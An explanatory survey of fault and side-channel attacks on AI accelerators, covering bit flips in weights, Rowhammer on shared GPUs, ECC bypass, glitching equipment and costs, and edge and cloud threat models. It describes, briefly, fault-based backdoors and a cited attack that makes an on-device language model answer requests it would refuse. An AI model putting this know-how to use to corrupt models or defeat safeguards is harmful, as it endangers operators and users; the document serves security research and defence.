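# Physical and fault attacks on AI accelerators: threat models for edge devices and for the cloud

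## What is a fault attack on an AI chip, and what does a threat model state?

In a fault attack, someone deliberately makes a chip compute or store a wrong value. The attacker may briefly lower the chip's supply voltage, fire an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held close to the chip, or run a program whose memory accesses disturb neighbouring memory cells. AI accelerators are chips that run neural networks fast, such as graphics processors (GPUs), the neural processing units in phones, and FPGAs, whose circuits the user configures. If the fault changes one of the network's values, the network may keep running and give wrong answers to ordinary inputs.

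These chips are used in edge devices and in the cloud. Edge devices, such as cameras, cars, phones and sensors, run a model where the data is produced, outside any guarded data centre. Anyone who buys or steals one can open the case and work on the chip for as long as they like. Cloud accelerators are kept in guarded data centres, and the customers who rent them (tenants) reach them only over a network. A tenant cannot hold a coil to the chip, but may share the chip and its memory with another tenant.

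Engineers first encountered faults as accidents. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the research to a 1975 paper reporting that cosmic rays had upset digital circuits in satellites four times in 17 years of operation. In 1997 a theoretical paper showed that hardware faults could break encryption, and cryptographic chips became the usual target. A cryptographic chip holds one secret, the key, which an attacker must recover exactly. An AI accelerator holds several things worth attacking, including the training data, the network's structure and its parameters, and an inexact copy of the parameters can work as well as the original (Tajik and Ganji, 2020, *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*).

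### Where a model sits while it runs

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that sets the order in which the chip multiplies and adds them. For each input, every layer also produces intermediate numbers, called activations. All of this moves through several kinds of memory on its way to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

| Place | What it holds | Effect of a fault | How long the effect lasts |
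|---|---|---|---|
| Flash or disk | The saved weights and program | Every later start loads a wrong model | Until someone rewrites the file |
| DRAM (main memory) | The loaded weights, the program, larger activations | A wrong weight enters every computation that uses it | Until the software reloads the model |
| On-chip memory (caches, buffers) | Copies of whatever the chip is using | Wrong values for one or more computations | Until new data replace them |
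| Registers and arithmetic units | The numbers and the instruction of the moment | A wrong product, a skipped instruction, sometimes a hang | One computation, unless the program stalls or saves the wrong result |

The smallest devices, microcontrollers, usually have no DRAM and work from flash and a little on-chip memory. An FPGA has an extra step: at power-on, it normally loads its configuration, the data that define its circuits, from a separate memory chip. A fault in that data changes the circuit itself.

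The last column of the table matters to an attacker. Weights do not change while a model is serving requests, so nothing overwrites a flipped bit (a stored 0 that has become 1, or the reverse). DRAM cells leak charge and need regular refreshing, but a refresh restores whatever value the cell holds, even if it is wrong. One successful flip in a weight can therefore affect thousands of answers. A fault in a multiplier corrupts one product in one layer for one input, and the attacker has to time it correctly. Tajik and Ganji also separate the two by method, saying that changing parameters takes a fault in memory, while disturbing multipliers and adders usually takes a timing fault, in which the circuit captures a result before its signals have settled.

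Skipping an instruction can corrupt a value. If the instruction was a jump or a comparison, skipping it can also send the program down the wrong path, where it may omit a layer or a security check, or run invalid code and hang.

Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, measured how much the location of a flip matters. They took a small network for recognising handwritten digits, compiled for an AMD-Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA, and flipped the roughly 47,000 bits of its file one at a time in software. After each flip they ran the network on the board against 10,000 test images. About 64% of the flips changed nothing, 15% reduced accuracy a little, 4.5% reduced it a lot, 8.7% crashed the application, and 8.1% locked up the system. Very little of the serious harm came from the weights. In the region that holds weights and biases (the constants that a network adds to its sums),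 0.33% of the bits were dangerous, compared with 22% to 35% in the regions that hold the network's code. Damage to certain region names near the end of the file froze the board, because the driver could not handle a name it did not recognise.

Those proportions will not hold for large models. Weights and biases took up only about a tenth of the 5.8-kilobyte file, but a language model with billions of weights uses nearly all its memory to store them, so a random bit flip will almost always hit a weight.

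### Side channels and adversarial inputs

Side-channel attacks often appear alongside fault attacks. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip rather than interfering with it, as in a fault attack. The chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing all vary with the data it handles, so enough careful measurements can reveal a key or a set of weights.

An adversarial input, such as a photograph with a few carefully altered pixels, causes an error without disturbing the hardware. The chip computes as designed, and the error comes from what the network learned in training. Adversarial inputs and fault attacks therefore need different defences. Error-correcting memory does not protect against an altered photograph, and a network trained to resist altered photographs can still fail when a fault changes one of its weights.

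Attackers can combine different kinds of attack, though. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who extracts the weights from one captured device, uses the copy to tune adversarial inputs, and then uses those inputs against similar models elsewhere.

### What attackers want

The simplest goal is to make the model less accurate overall. Forcing a chosen wrong answer on one particular input is harder, because the attacker wants the other answers to stay right so that nobody notices. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) simulated this with single bit flips, allowing less than a 5% loss of overall accuracy. Fewer bits worked for this than for general damage, but in one digit classifier, a flip in any of 141 of the 21,840 parameters could make it read a particular 4 as a 6. *TFL* (2026) describes a similar progression in work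 on language models, from flips that make a model unusable to flips that leave its prose fluent but its content wrong.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes a set of bits so that the network gives an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a secret trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Faults can also help an attacker steal a model by revealing its weights. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes an earlier simulated attack that flipped the signs of intermediate values and recovered the weights from the changed outputs, with an error below 10⁻¹³.

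Some fault attacks target the machine running the model rather than the model itself. An attacker may take control of the machine by flipping a bit in the page tables, the records that determine which program may access which memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) gained full administrator rights this way on a GPU. If the attacker has physical access to the device, a well-timed fault may make it skip the check that ensures only genuine software can start.

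Denial of service comes last, and its value depends on who is attacking. Breier and colleagues remark that an attacker can usually achieve it by simpler means, such as cutting the power. That is true of someone holding the device, but a cloud tenant can't cut the power, so crashing a shared machine from inside is a real gain. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses flips to trap a language model in endless generation, which ties up the hardware without crashing it.

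### What one flipped bit does to a weight

How much harm a flip does depends first on how the chip writes its numbers. Take 16-bit floating point, a common format on GPUs. It has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e* between 0 and 31, and ten further bits *m*, the mantissa, for the digits after the point. For ordinary ("normal") numbers the value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × 1.*m*

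A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so *e* is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 changes *e* to 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655. Adding 16 to the exponent multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and this flip does the same to every normal weight of magnitude below 1. The effect is worse for magnitudes between 1 and 2, because the exponent field becomes all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". Flipping the sign bit only turns 0.01 into −0.01, and a flip in the mantissa changes the value by at most half.

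An 8-bit integer works differently. The software picks a step size for a block of weights and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. In the usual scheme, which Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, write out, the step is the largest weight in the block divided by 127, and the stored number is

*q* = −128 *b*₇ + 64 *b*₆ + 32 *b*₅ + … + 2 *b*₁ + *b*₀

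where each *b* is one bit. Suppose the largest weight is 0.5, which makes the step about 0.0039. The weight 0.01 rounds to 3 steps, or 00000011. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is 3 − 128 = −125 steps, or about −0.49. That is a big error for a small weight, but it has a ceiling. No flip can push the weight noticeably beyond the largest value the block already contained. Breier and colleagues found the difference on real hardware, where a single electromagnetic pulse ruined floating-point image classifiers and generally left 8-bit ones with much more of their accuracy.

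A weight of 655 is so damaging because a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so one product hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others dominates the sum. The next layer receives that sum as an input, and the error carries through the remaining layers to the output.

This finding became widely known in 2019, when Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. For the eight smallest, they tried every bit in both directions. Testing every bit of the large classifier VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so for models of that size they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit. Every classifier had at least one parameter where a single flip destroyed over 90% of the accuracy, and in most of them, a flip in any of 40% to 50% of the parameters could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. Where they counted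 the two directions separately, all the harmful flips went from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks a weight towards zero, which has little effect on the network. Before this work, networks were generally thought to tolerate damage, and in one earlier experiment random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters lowered an image classifier's accuracy by no more than 5%. Random errors show the effect of an average bit, though, and an attacker looks for the most damaging one.

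These were 32-bit models, and Hong and colleagues suggested low-precision numbers as a partial remedy. The arithmetic above supports them, but the remedy has turned out weaker than it looked. Gongye and Fei found a weakness in the scaling factors, which an 8-bit network uses to bring each layer's results back into range. One such factor was 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping its top bit turned it into 6, which pushed most of the layer's outputs to the limits of their range and reduced the network to guessing. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in large language models after one flip, at several precisions. Random flips sometimes hit such a bit too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which random flips struck about three in every ten thousand bits of a small language model's 8-bit weights. Most trials did little damage, but 26 were catastrophic, and some of those were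 due to a single bit.

The number of such bits varies widely between models. Wang and colleagues used five search methods, each of which picked 64 promising bits in the 8-bit weights of each of three language models. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips each cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a general knowledge test by at least half. On Gemma-2-2B, the same method found no bit whose flip reduced accuracy by even a tenth. The claim that one flip can ruin a network therefore applies to the worst bit in a particular model, and the attacker still has to find that bit and reach it.

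### How memory repairs a flipped bit

Many GPUs and servers can use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The common kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

Each position in a word has a number, starting from 1 and written in binary. One check bit covers all positions whose number ends in 1, another covers those with a 1 in the second-last place, and so on. Each check bit is set so that its group has an even number of ones. If the bit at position 5 (binary 101) flips, the first and third checks fail and the second passes. Reading each failure as 1 and each pass as 0 gives 101, the position of the bad bit, and the memory controller flips that bit back. One more check bit covers the whole word and shows whether the number of flips was odd or even.

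If two bits flip, for example at positions 3 and 5, the pattern reads 6, but the overall check shows an even number of flips. The controller detects an error but cannot locate it. If three bits flip, at positions 3, 5 and 9, the pattern reads 15 and the overall check shows an odd number, as it would for a single flip. The controller therefore flips the bit at position 15, which was correct, and passes on a word with four wrong bits and no warning. Not every triple flip ends this way, because in a longer word the pattern may point to a position that does not exist.

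Lin and colleagues infer from earlier analyses that NVIDIA's workstation GPUs store one ECC check byte for every 16 bytes of data. A single flip only increments a counter. After a double flip, an Ampere GPU aborts all running programs and needs a reset. ECC therefore turns many attempts at corruption into crashes, which still serves an attacker who wants a crash. For its data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA describes further measures, including error containment, which is meant to let programs keep running if a memory error has not affected them. With ECC, an attacker needs two or three flips within one small word instead of one, but Lin and colleagues did bypass it on a workstation GPU.

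### What a threat model states

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford, and what its writers assume to be safe. Without one, nobody can say whether an attack is practical. Hong and colleagues' figures for VGG16 show how much the chance of success depends on what the attacker knows and can control. Flipping the top exponent bit does serious harm in about 42% of the network's parameters. An attacker who knows the model and can choose the bit will succeed every time. One who can target the top exponent bit but knows nothing about the model has about a 42% chance. One who cannot target any particular bit has about a 1.3% chance, because each parameter has 32 bits and this estimate counts only the top exponent bit as harmful.

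A threat model has to state the attacker's goal first, because the goal determines what counts as success. A thousand random bit flips may be enough to cause a crash but useless for planting a backdoor. Lack of knowledge about the model used to be a serious obstacle, but it mostly isn't for models whose weights anyone can download. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who searches such a public model on their own machine for bits to flip, then flips the same positions in a product built on it without seeing the product's own weights. Their threat model grants the attacker one flip anywhere and treats how to cause it as out of scope. That is a fair way to study the damage, but it covers only half of the attack.

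Published attacks differ most in the access they require. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips in a discrete GPU's memory caused by Rowhammer, a technique that activates DRAM rows so rapidly that cells in nearby rows lose their charge. Its threat model assumes that the attacker runs ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, that both parties' data lie in the same memory bank, and that ECC is off. This model doesn't cover a tenant who has sole use of the GPU or leaves ECC on, and claiming that such a tenant is at risk would require further evidence.

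Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to state the number of queries or measurements, the hours, the equipment and the number of captured devices that the attacker may use up. They sort attackers into four profiles: those who can only send inputs and see outputs, those who control software on the device, those who hold the device, and those with a laboratory that can open the chip package and probe inside. The profiles are not in strict order of increasing power, because software alone can trigger some faults, and holding a device does not by itself give control of its protected parts. Attackers also differ in how much time they have. A car's owner can work on its computer for a year, while a cloud tenant pays by the hour, and the tenant sharing the hardware may be gone the next day.

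Finally, a threat model states who and what is trusted, the part writers most easily omit. Oesch and colleagues trust the company that builds the model and the process that releases it, and they say that a backdoor shipped in an official update is therefore outside their main scenario. Most work on shared GPUs takes for granted that nobody tampers with the server, an assumption that covers the building, the power supply and every technician with a key to the rack.

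## What can an attacker reach at the edge, and what in the cloud?

An attacker can cause a fault only through physical contact with the hardware or a program running on it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) similarly divides attackers into physical ones, who can put a probe on a device such as a smart camera, and remote ones, who work entirely through software, often in a shared cloud. This division is too coarse to show which attacks are practical, because it leaves out how long a physical attacker has with the device. A passer-by may have two minutes with a doorbell camera, while its owner may have two years.

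The table below splits the attackers further. The package surface is the outside of the chip's casing, where an attacker could hold a coil. The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory. Native code runs directly on the device or the GPU, unlike queries sent to a finished service.

| Attacker | Power pins and clock | Package surface | Memory bus | DRAM shared with the victim's data | Native code |
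|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edge:** owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the memory is a separate chip | Only if the owner can run code | Only if the device is unlocked |
| Thief | Yes | Yes | As for the owner | Rarely | Rarely, without a password |
| Passer-by | Rarely | Rarely, because the case is in the way | No | No | No |
| Remote attacker with software on the device | No contact, but some chips let software set voltage or speed | No | No | Yes, if the device has DRAM | Yes |
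| **Cloud:** user who sends queries | No | No | No | No control over it | No |
| Tenant with a whole GPU | No | No | No | Not with other tenants | Yes |
| Co-tenant on a time-sliced GPU | No | No | No | Yes, possibly in the same bank | Yes |
| Tenant of a MIG partition | No | No | No | Same GPU, separate channels | Yes |
| Tenant of a shared FPGA | No contact, but a shared supply | No | No | Depends on the board | Yes, and their own circuits |
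| Technician | Yes | Yes, after removing the cooler | The server's main memory; HBM sits inside the GPU package | No | Not usually |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | As for the technician | Yes | Yes |

"No" in the power column means the attacker has no direct contact with the power supply. Any program still shifts the supply voltage slightly by changing how much current its chip draws, and a tenant of a shared FPGA can build circuits that do this on purpose.

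The attacker's circumstances matter as much as their access. For example, an attack that works once in ten thousand tries may be practical for the device's owner but useless to a technician.

| Attacker | Time | Practice beforehand | Risk of detection | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edge:** owner | Months or years | On the device itself and on spares | Very low, unless the device reports to its maker | Restarts it, or buys another |
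| Thief | Days to months | On a bought unit | Low once away from the site | Restarts it, but has no second stolen unit |
| Passer-by | Minutes | On a bought unit | High | Someone may come to look |
| Remote attacker with software on the device | Until someone finds the intrusion | On a bought unit | Depends on monitoring | May have to break in again |
| **Cloud:** user who sends queries | While the account is open | On a downloaded copy, if the model is public | The provider can log every query | The provider restarts the service |
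| Tenant with a whole GPU | As long as they pay | On the same GPU | Low inside their own machine | Loses their own work and waits for a reset |
| Co-tenant on a time-sliced GPU | While both tenants are on the GPU | On the same model of GPU, but weak cells differ | Error counts and resets, if anyone watches them | Both tenants' jobs may stop |
| Tenant of a MIG partition | The rental period | On the same model of GPU | As for the co-tenant | Neighbours may keep running |
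| Tenant of a shared FPGA | The rental period | On the same model of board | The operator can inspect a circuit before loading it | The board may need a reset |
| Technician | Minutes to hours | On second-hand hardware | Cameras, door logs, a visible outage | Has to explain the outage |
| Operator | No limit | On its own stock | Only a tenant's checks could reveal it | Can call it a routine failure |

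### Attackers at the edge

The owner of an edge device is the attacker in the strongest position. They can open the case, ruin a few units while learning, and restart after every crash without anyone noticing. The victim may be the manufacturer, who wanted to keep the model secret, or the people whom the model's restrictions are meant to protect. The threat model in *FATCAT* (2026) covers an owner who wants the language model on their device to comply with requests it would normally refuse, as well as a third party with access to the device. Both lack a login and can reach the model only through its ordinary input.

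An attacker who already holds an unprotected device has no reason to cause a fault in it. According to *FATCAT*, the attacker could instead put an altered model on the disk, rewrite the device's software, or log in and edit the weights. If the weights are public, the attacker can also run an unrestricted copy on another computer. Faults are therefore mainly of interest on locked devices, and only when the attacker needs that particular device to misbehave or wants something that exists only inside it.

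A thief has the owner's physical access but usually not the password. The owner may report the loss and cut the device off from its online accounts, but that doesn't protect a key or a model stored inside. The thief can buy an identical unit to practise on, but one mistake may still destroy the only stolen device. A passer-by has to practise in the same way, because they may have only a few minutes in public, which is too little time to search for the right spot on a chip.

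*AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) adds insiders and malicious vendors to the people who might cause faults in edge accelerators. A vendor handles the device before the customer does, and a repair shop may keep it for a day. While they have the device, both have much the same access as an owner.

A remote attacker on an edge device has to cause faults from software, either by Rowhammer or by misusing the energy-saving controls that adjust voltage and clock speed on some chips. An attacker with full control of the device's software can overwrite the model directly, so these faults are useful mainly to one whose program has limited rights and must get past a security barrier.

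### Attackers in the cloud

An attacker who only sends queries to a hosted model can't choose which memory addresses the GPU reads or how quickly it reads them. *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* therefore assume an attacker who can run programs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but has no administrator rights.

A tenant can rent the same model of GPU to practice on, but this is less helpful than buying a second doorbell camera. Lin and colleagues point out that vulnerability to Rowhammer varies from chip to chip, so an attacker who practices on one card learns the method but not where the weak cells are on another. The attacker must first find the weak cells on the card the victim will use, by hammering their own allocated memory there. In the *GPUHammer* experiments, this search took about 30 hours per memory bank. Later attacks found flips much faster, but the attacker still loses the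 work if the cloud moves either party to another card.

A crash also hinders an attacker more in the cloud. When an uncorrectable memory error halts an Ampere GPU, the attacker's own programs stop too, and *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) reports that recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. At the next reset, the GPU permanently replaces the affected memory row with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 on the whole card, the GPU sets a flag that qualifies the card for return as defective.

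These events leave records that an administrator can monitor. Any user can read the GPU's count of corrected errors, so an attacker can also use it to find bit flips. Lin and colleagues found two gaps in this monitoring. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip that ECC miscorrects does not trigger a row replacement. With ECC off, the GPU has no check bits, so it cannot count errors.

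Renting a whole GPU keeps other tenants off it, but a program inside the tenant's own machine can still attack. Tenants may well run programs that they did not write. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* lists a downloaded model, a software package fetched by a training script, and an AI agent in a sandbox as examples. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, and *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how a program can corrupt its own page tables to reach the rest of the GPU's memory, and possibly go on to take over the whole machine through the GPU's driver.

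Cloud technicians and operators have physical access like an edge attacker's, but to hardware that other people are using. A technician has to act between other duties, in a building with cameras, and someone will notice if the server fails. The operator also decides which tenants share a chip and which software manages it. Confidential computing is meant to protect tenants from the operator.

### What tenants of one GPU physically share

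Rowhammer acts between nearby rows of the same memory bank, so one tenant can use it to reach another's data only if their rows are close together in the same bank. The RTX A6000, the workstation GPU in the *GPUHammer* experiments, has 12 memory chips that form 12 to 24 channels, which are independent paths between the GPU and its memory. Each channel has 16 banks, and each bank has 16,000 to 32,000 rows of one or two kilobytes. Tenants whose data is in different channels have no neighbouring rows, so they can't reach each other's data this way.

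By default, programs share an NVIDIA GPU through time-slicing. According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), each program in turn gets the whole chip for a fixed period, so two programs never compute at the same moment. Their data, however, can stay in memory between turns, and nothing keeps one program's data out of the memory banks that another is using. Lin and colleagues cite a scheduler whose turns last 250 milliseconds by default, and they measured the refresh period of the A6000's memory at 22 milliseconds. One turn therefore covers about eleven refresh periods, and a hammering program needs only one to flip a bit.

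The vendors describe the resulting isolation differently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns of "no memory or fault-isolation" between the sharers, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists software isolation of address spaces, performance and errors. The two descriptions of memory can be reconciled, because address-space isolation only stops a program from directly reading or writing its neighbour's data. It doesn't control where the data are physically stored, so it doesn't prevent a Rowhammer attack, in which the attacker accesses only their own rows.

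NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs compute on a GPU at the same time through one server process. A fatal GPU fault caused by one program makes the others running at that moment fail too. For that reason, *Taming GPU Underutilization* calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users, and Google Cloud recommends it for cooperating processes that act as a single application. *GPUBreach* nevertheless describes different users sharing a GPU through MPS when their programs run in containers, which are software packages that share one operating system.

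MIG divides the GPU hardware itself. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory has seven compute slices and eight five-gigabyte memory slices, according to *OrigaMIG* (2026), and each partition gets a fixed combination of them. MIG splits the memory by channel, so no bank holds data from two partitions. Lin and colleagues conclude that MIG blocks the tampering between tenants that they demonstrated in *GPUHammer*, but they did not try other Rowhammer attacks on partitioned GPUs.

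Partitions with separate memory may still share other resources. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, examined NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU and a general-purpose processor (CPU) in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters track these accesses, and after 256 accesses to a page (here a 64-kilobyte block), the driver moves that page into GPU memory.

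In a test of whether MIG separates these counters, one program accessed a page 254 times and paused while a second program, in another partition, accessed several hundred pages of its own. The first program then made its two remaining accesses. Once the second program had used about 360 to 380 pages, the expected move tended not to happen, because those pages had taken over the first program's counter. The limit was the same with and without MIG. Two cooperating programs could use this effect to pass about 8,500 bits per second between partitions that should not communicate.

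This is a side channel and alters no data, but it shows that a MIG tenant still shares hardware and a driver with its neighbours. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not regard them as a security issue, saying that the leak was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink.

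MIG can also be combined with time-slicing. Google Cloud recommends running several containers on each partition to get the most out of a GPU. Containers in the same partition share memory channels and presumably banks, so the protection between partitions doesn't apply to them. A customer who buys a MIG partition therefore needs to know whether other customers' containers run in it.

With pass-through, one virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system) gets the entire GPU. Other virtual machines on the server cannot use that GPU, so its memory holds no other customer's data during the rental. The tenant can still divide the GPU, because NVIDIA supports time-slicing inside a pass-through virtual machine. Confidential computing restricts sharing further. The confidential machines described in Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE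 Nodes* each have one H100 GPU and do not support time-sharing or MIG.

### What clouds offer, and who shares with whom

Public clouds mainly use pass-through to give virtual machines access to GPUs, according to *MaLV-OS* (2025). Customers pay for whole GPUs even when they leave them partly idle, and the paper lists prices of about $33 to $41 an hour for an Amazon machine with eight A100s. NVIDIA also sells vGPU software, which gives a virtual machine part of a GPU, but *MaLV-OS* describes its use in public clouds as limited because it is proprietary.

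The large clouds support time-slicing, but mostly as an option that customers turn on themselves through Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a group of machines. At Google, the customer sets the number of containers per GPU, either for a group of machines or for a single job. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes time-slicing as available on every type of NVIDIA machine that Amazon rents out, with no memory or compute isolation between the containers sharing a GPU. So containers that share a GPU at Amazon or Google normally belong to the same customer.

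But that customer may have customers of its own. A company can rent whole GPUs from a large cloud, slice them, and sell the slices to the public as programming notebooks or hosted models. The cloud provider sees hundreds of strangers as a single tenant, and their protection from one another depends on how the company has configured its cluster. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* attributes most production failures in shared GPU systems to mismatched isolation layers, such as a scheduler that mixes GPUs across the intended boundaries. It gives no figures, but the problem is plausible and could lead tenants to share hardware by mistake.

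Smaller GPU hosts have a stronger reason to share GPUs between customers. The Next Web describes time-sharing between users as common in cloud AI services, and says that "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, are in the business of selling shared GPU time by the hour. *GPUThor* advises against sharing a GPU between tenants who do not trust each other, but following that advice would raise these companies' costs. Customers of smaller hosts may also have less control over protective settings. For *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues tested A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards rented from a provider that did not let them turn ECC on. Amazon and Google leave the choice to customers, who can turn ECC off.

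Research computing also runs strangers' programs on shared hardware. OSG, a consortium that pools computers from universities and laboratories, warned its members about *GPUThor* in August 2026. OSG (2026) asks them to prioritize shared systems, GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and machines on which users can run arbitrary GPU programs. Its pool has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6, though NVIDIA does not list either as confirmed vulnerable.

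There seem to be no public figures on how often customers who don't trust each other share a GPU by time-slicing. The Next Web calls this "common" but gives no figures, and the large clouds' own documentation suggests that customers usually get whole GPUs or share one only within their own account. The arrangement that *GPUHammer* assumes therefore exists, but it is probably unusual between direct customers of the largest clouds. It is more likely on services built on top of those clouds and at smaller hosts.

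### How far one success spreads

An attacker who corrupts the weights in one doorbell camera affects only that camera, and would have to visit a thousand cameras to affect a thousand in the same way. In a data centre, one GPU may serve many people with a single copy of a model. If it handles 20 requests a second, a corrupted weight that goes unnoticed for a day is used in about 1.7 million answers. But a large service spreads its traffic over many copies. With 500 copies, one corrupted GPU affects only 0.2% of requests, and the attacker usually can't choose whose.

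An attack on one edge device can affect others if the device holds a secret that works elsewhere. Oesch and colleagues ask what an attacker can obtain from a single device, and what the attacker can then do to other devices. Suppose a manufacturer encrypts its model and puts the same decryption key in every camera. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera can decrypt every copy. Giving each camera its own key prevents that, but it doesn't keep the model secret, because the decrypted weights are the same in every camera and an attacker needs to extract them from only one. Separate keys are more useful against impersonation, because a key stolen from one camera lets the attacker pose only as that camera.

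Altering other devices is harder than learning their secrets. An attacker could alter them remotely with the manufacturer's update-signing key, but a well-designed device holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. So although secrets stolen from one edge device can compromise the confidentiality of a whole product line, corrupting a weight on that device normally doesn't affect the others.

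In the cloud, how far an attack spreads depends on what the attacker gains. A crash on a time-sliced GPU interrupts everyone using that card. Administrator rights on the host machine expose every container on it and possibly the workloads on its other GPUs (a large server often has eight in total). An operator can change the software on all the servers at once, while a technician who tampers by hand has to repeat the work on each one, much as an edge attacker does with each camera.

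## How does someone holding a device cause a fault, and what does it take?

Someone with physical access to an edge device can disturb its chip in four main ways. They can briefly change the supply voltage (a voltage glitch) or the clock signal (a clock glitch), fire a pulse from a coil held close to the package (electromagnetic fault injection, or EMFI), or shine a laser on the bare silicon. Most published work on these methods concerns microcontrollers and cryptographic chips, but the physics is the same in an AI accelerator.

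### From a disturbance to a wrong bit

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, a register captures the bits at its input and passes them to a block of logic, such as a multiplier. The result has to reach the next register before the next tick, which gives the condition

*r* + *d* + *s* ≤ *T*

Here *r* is the time the first register takes to put out its new value, and *d* is the delay along the slowest path through the logic. The setup time *s* is how long the signal must hold steady at the second register before the tick, and the clock period *T* is the time between ticks. If *T* is 1 nanosecond, *r* is 0.05, *d* is 0.85 and *s* is 0.05, then *r*, *d* and *s* add up to 0.95 nanoseconds, which leaves 0.05 to spare.

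A clock glitch makes one tick arrive early. If it comes only 0.9 nanoseconds after the previous tick, the register captures its input before the signal has settled. The register may store the new bit or the old one, or it may be left at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1 and then settle to either value. Liu and colleagues compare this last case to a ball on top of a hill that will roll into one of two valleys, with no way to predict which.

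A voltage glitch makes *d* longer because transistors switch more weakly at a lower voltage, so signals take longer to pass through the logic. In the example, a slowdown of 10% raises *d* to 0.935 and the total to 1.035 nanoseconds, which is too late. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults, and *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) attributes faults from overheating and constant underpowering to the same mechanism. Even a brief rise in voltage can cause a fault, because the supply then oscillates and dips below its normal level.

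The slowest paths fail first. In a multiplier, the top bits of the product usually arrive last because they depend on carries from the lower bits, so a mild timing fault tends to corrupt the bits that most affect the product's value.

In EMFI, a strong current through the coil creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces currents in the chip's wiring and briefly changes the voltage under the coil. This change may produce a wrong bit by slowing the nearby logic, as a voltage glitch does across the whole chip, or by disturbing a register directly as it captures its input, even if the signal arrived in time. According to Liu and colleagues, experiments suggest that both can happen in one attack. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (Koffas and Vadnala, 2023) reports that pulses forced bits to 0 or to 1 as well as causing timing errors.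 The direction of the current may also matter. *EMMap* (Santhosh, Naik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reversing the coil's polarity changed which kind of bit flip was most common. An attacker could use this against a neural network, where a flip from 0 to 1 in a floating-point exponent does far more harm than a flip from 1 to 0.

A laser acts directly on a chip's transistors. Light with enough energy knocks electrons loose in the silicon, and the electric field inside a transistor's junctions sweeps them to one side. This creates a brief current that can change a signal or flip a stored bit. Metal wiring covers the front of a chip, so attackers usually aim at the back, using infrared light that can pass through silicon.

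### What each method requires

The prices below come mainly from Liu and colleagues and from Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*

| Method | What the attacker must reach | Area affected | Precision in time | Equipment | Risk to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | A supply line, often after removing capacitors | Everything on that line | One or more clock cycles | $30 to $600 | Low, mostly from altering the board |
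| Clock glitch | An external clock input | Everything that runs on that clock | One clock cycle | $50 to $600 | Low |
| EMFI | The package surface | A region under the coil, often millimetres wide | One cycle on a slow chip, several on a fast one | A few hundred dollars if home-made, about $30,000 for a full bench | Moderate, because too strong a pulse can destroy it |
| Laser | Bare silicon, usually the back | Micrometres | Nanoseconds | Under $500 if home-made, $100,000 or more for a laboratory | High, both from opening the package and from the light |

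Clock glitching is the simplest of the four, but it doesn't work on chips that generate their own clock. Voltage glitching applies more widely, since every chip needs power, but capacitors next to the chip on the circuit board make it harder by smoothing out brief dips in voltage. Koffas and Vadnala removed these capacitors and disconnected the processor's supply pins from the rest of the board so they could power it directly. Afterwards the processor ran reliably only up to three quarters of its maximum speed.

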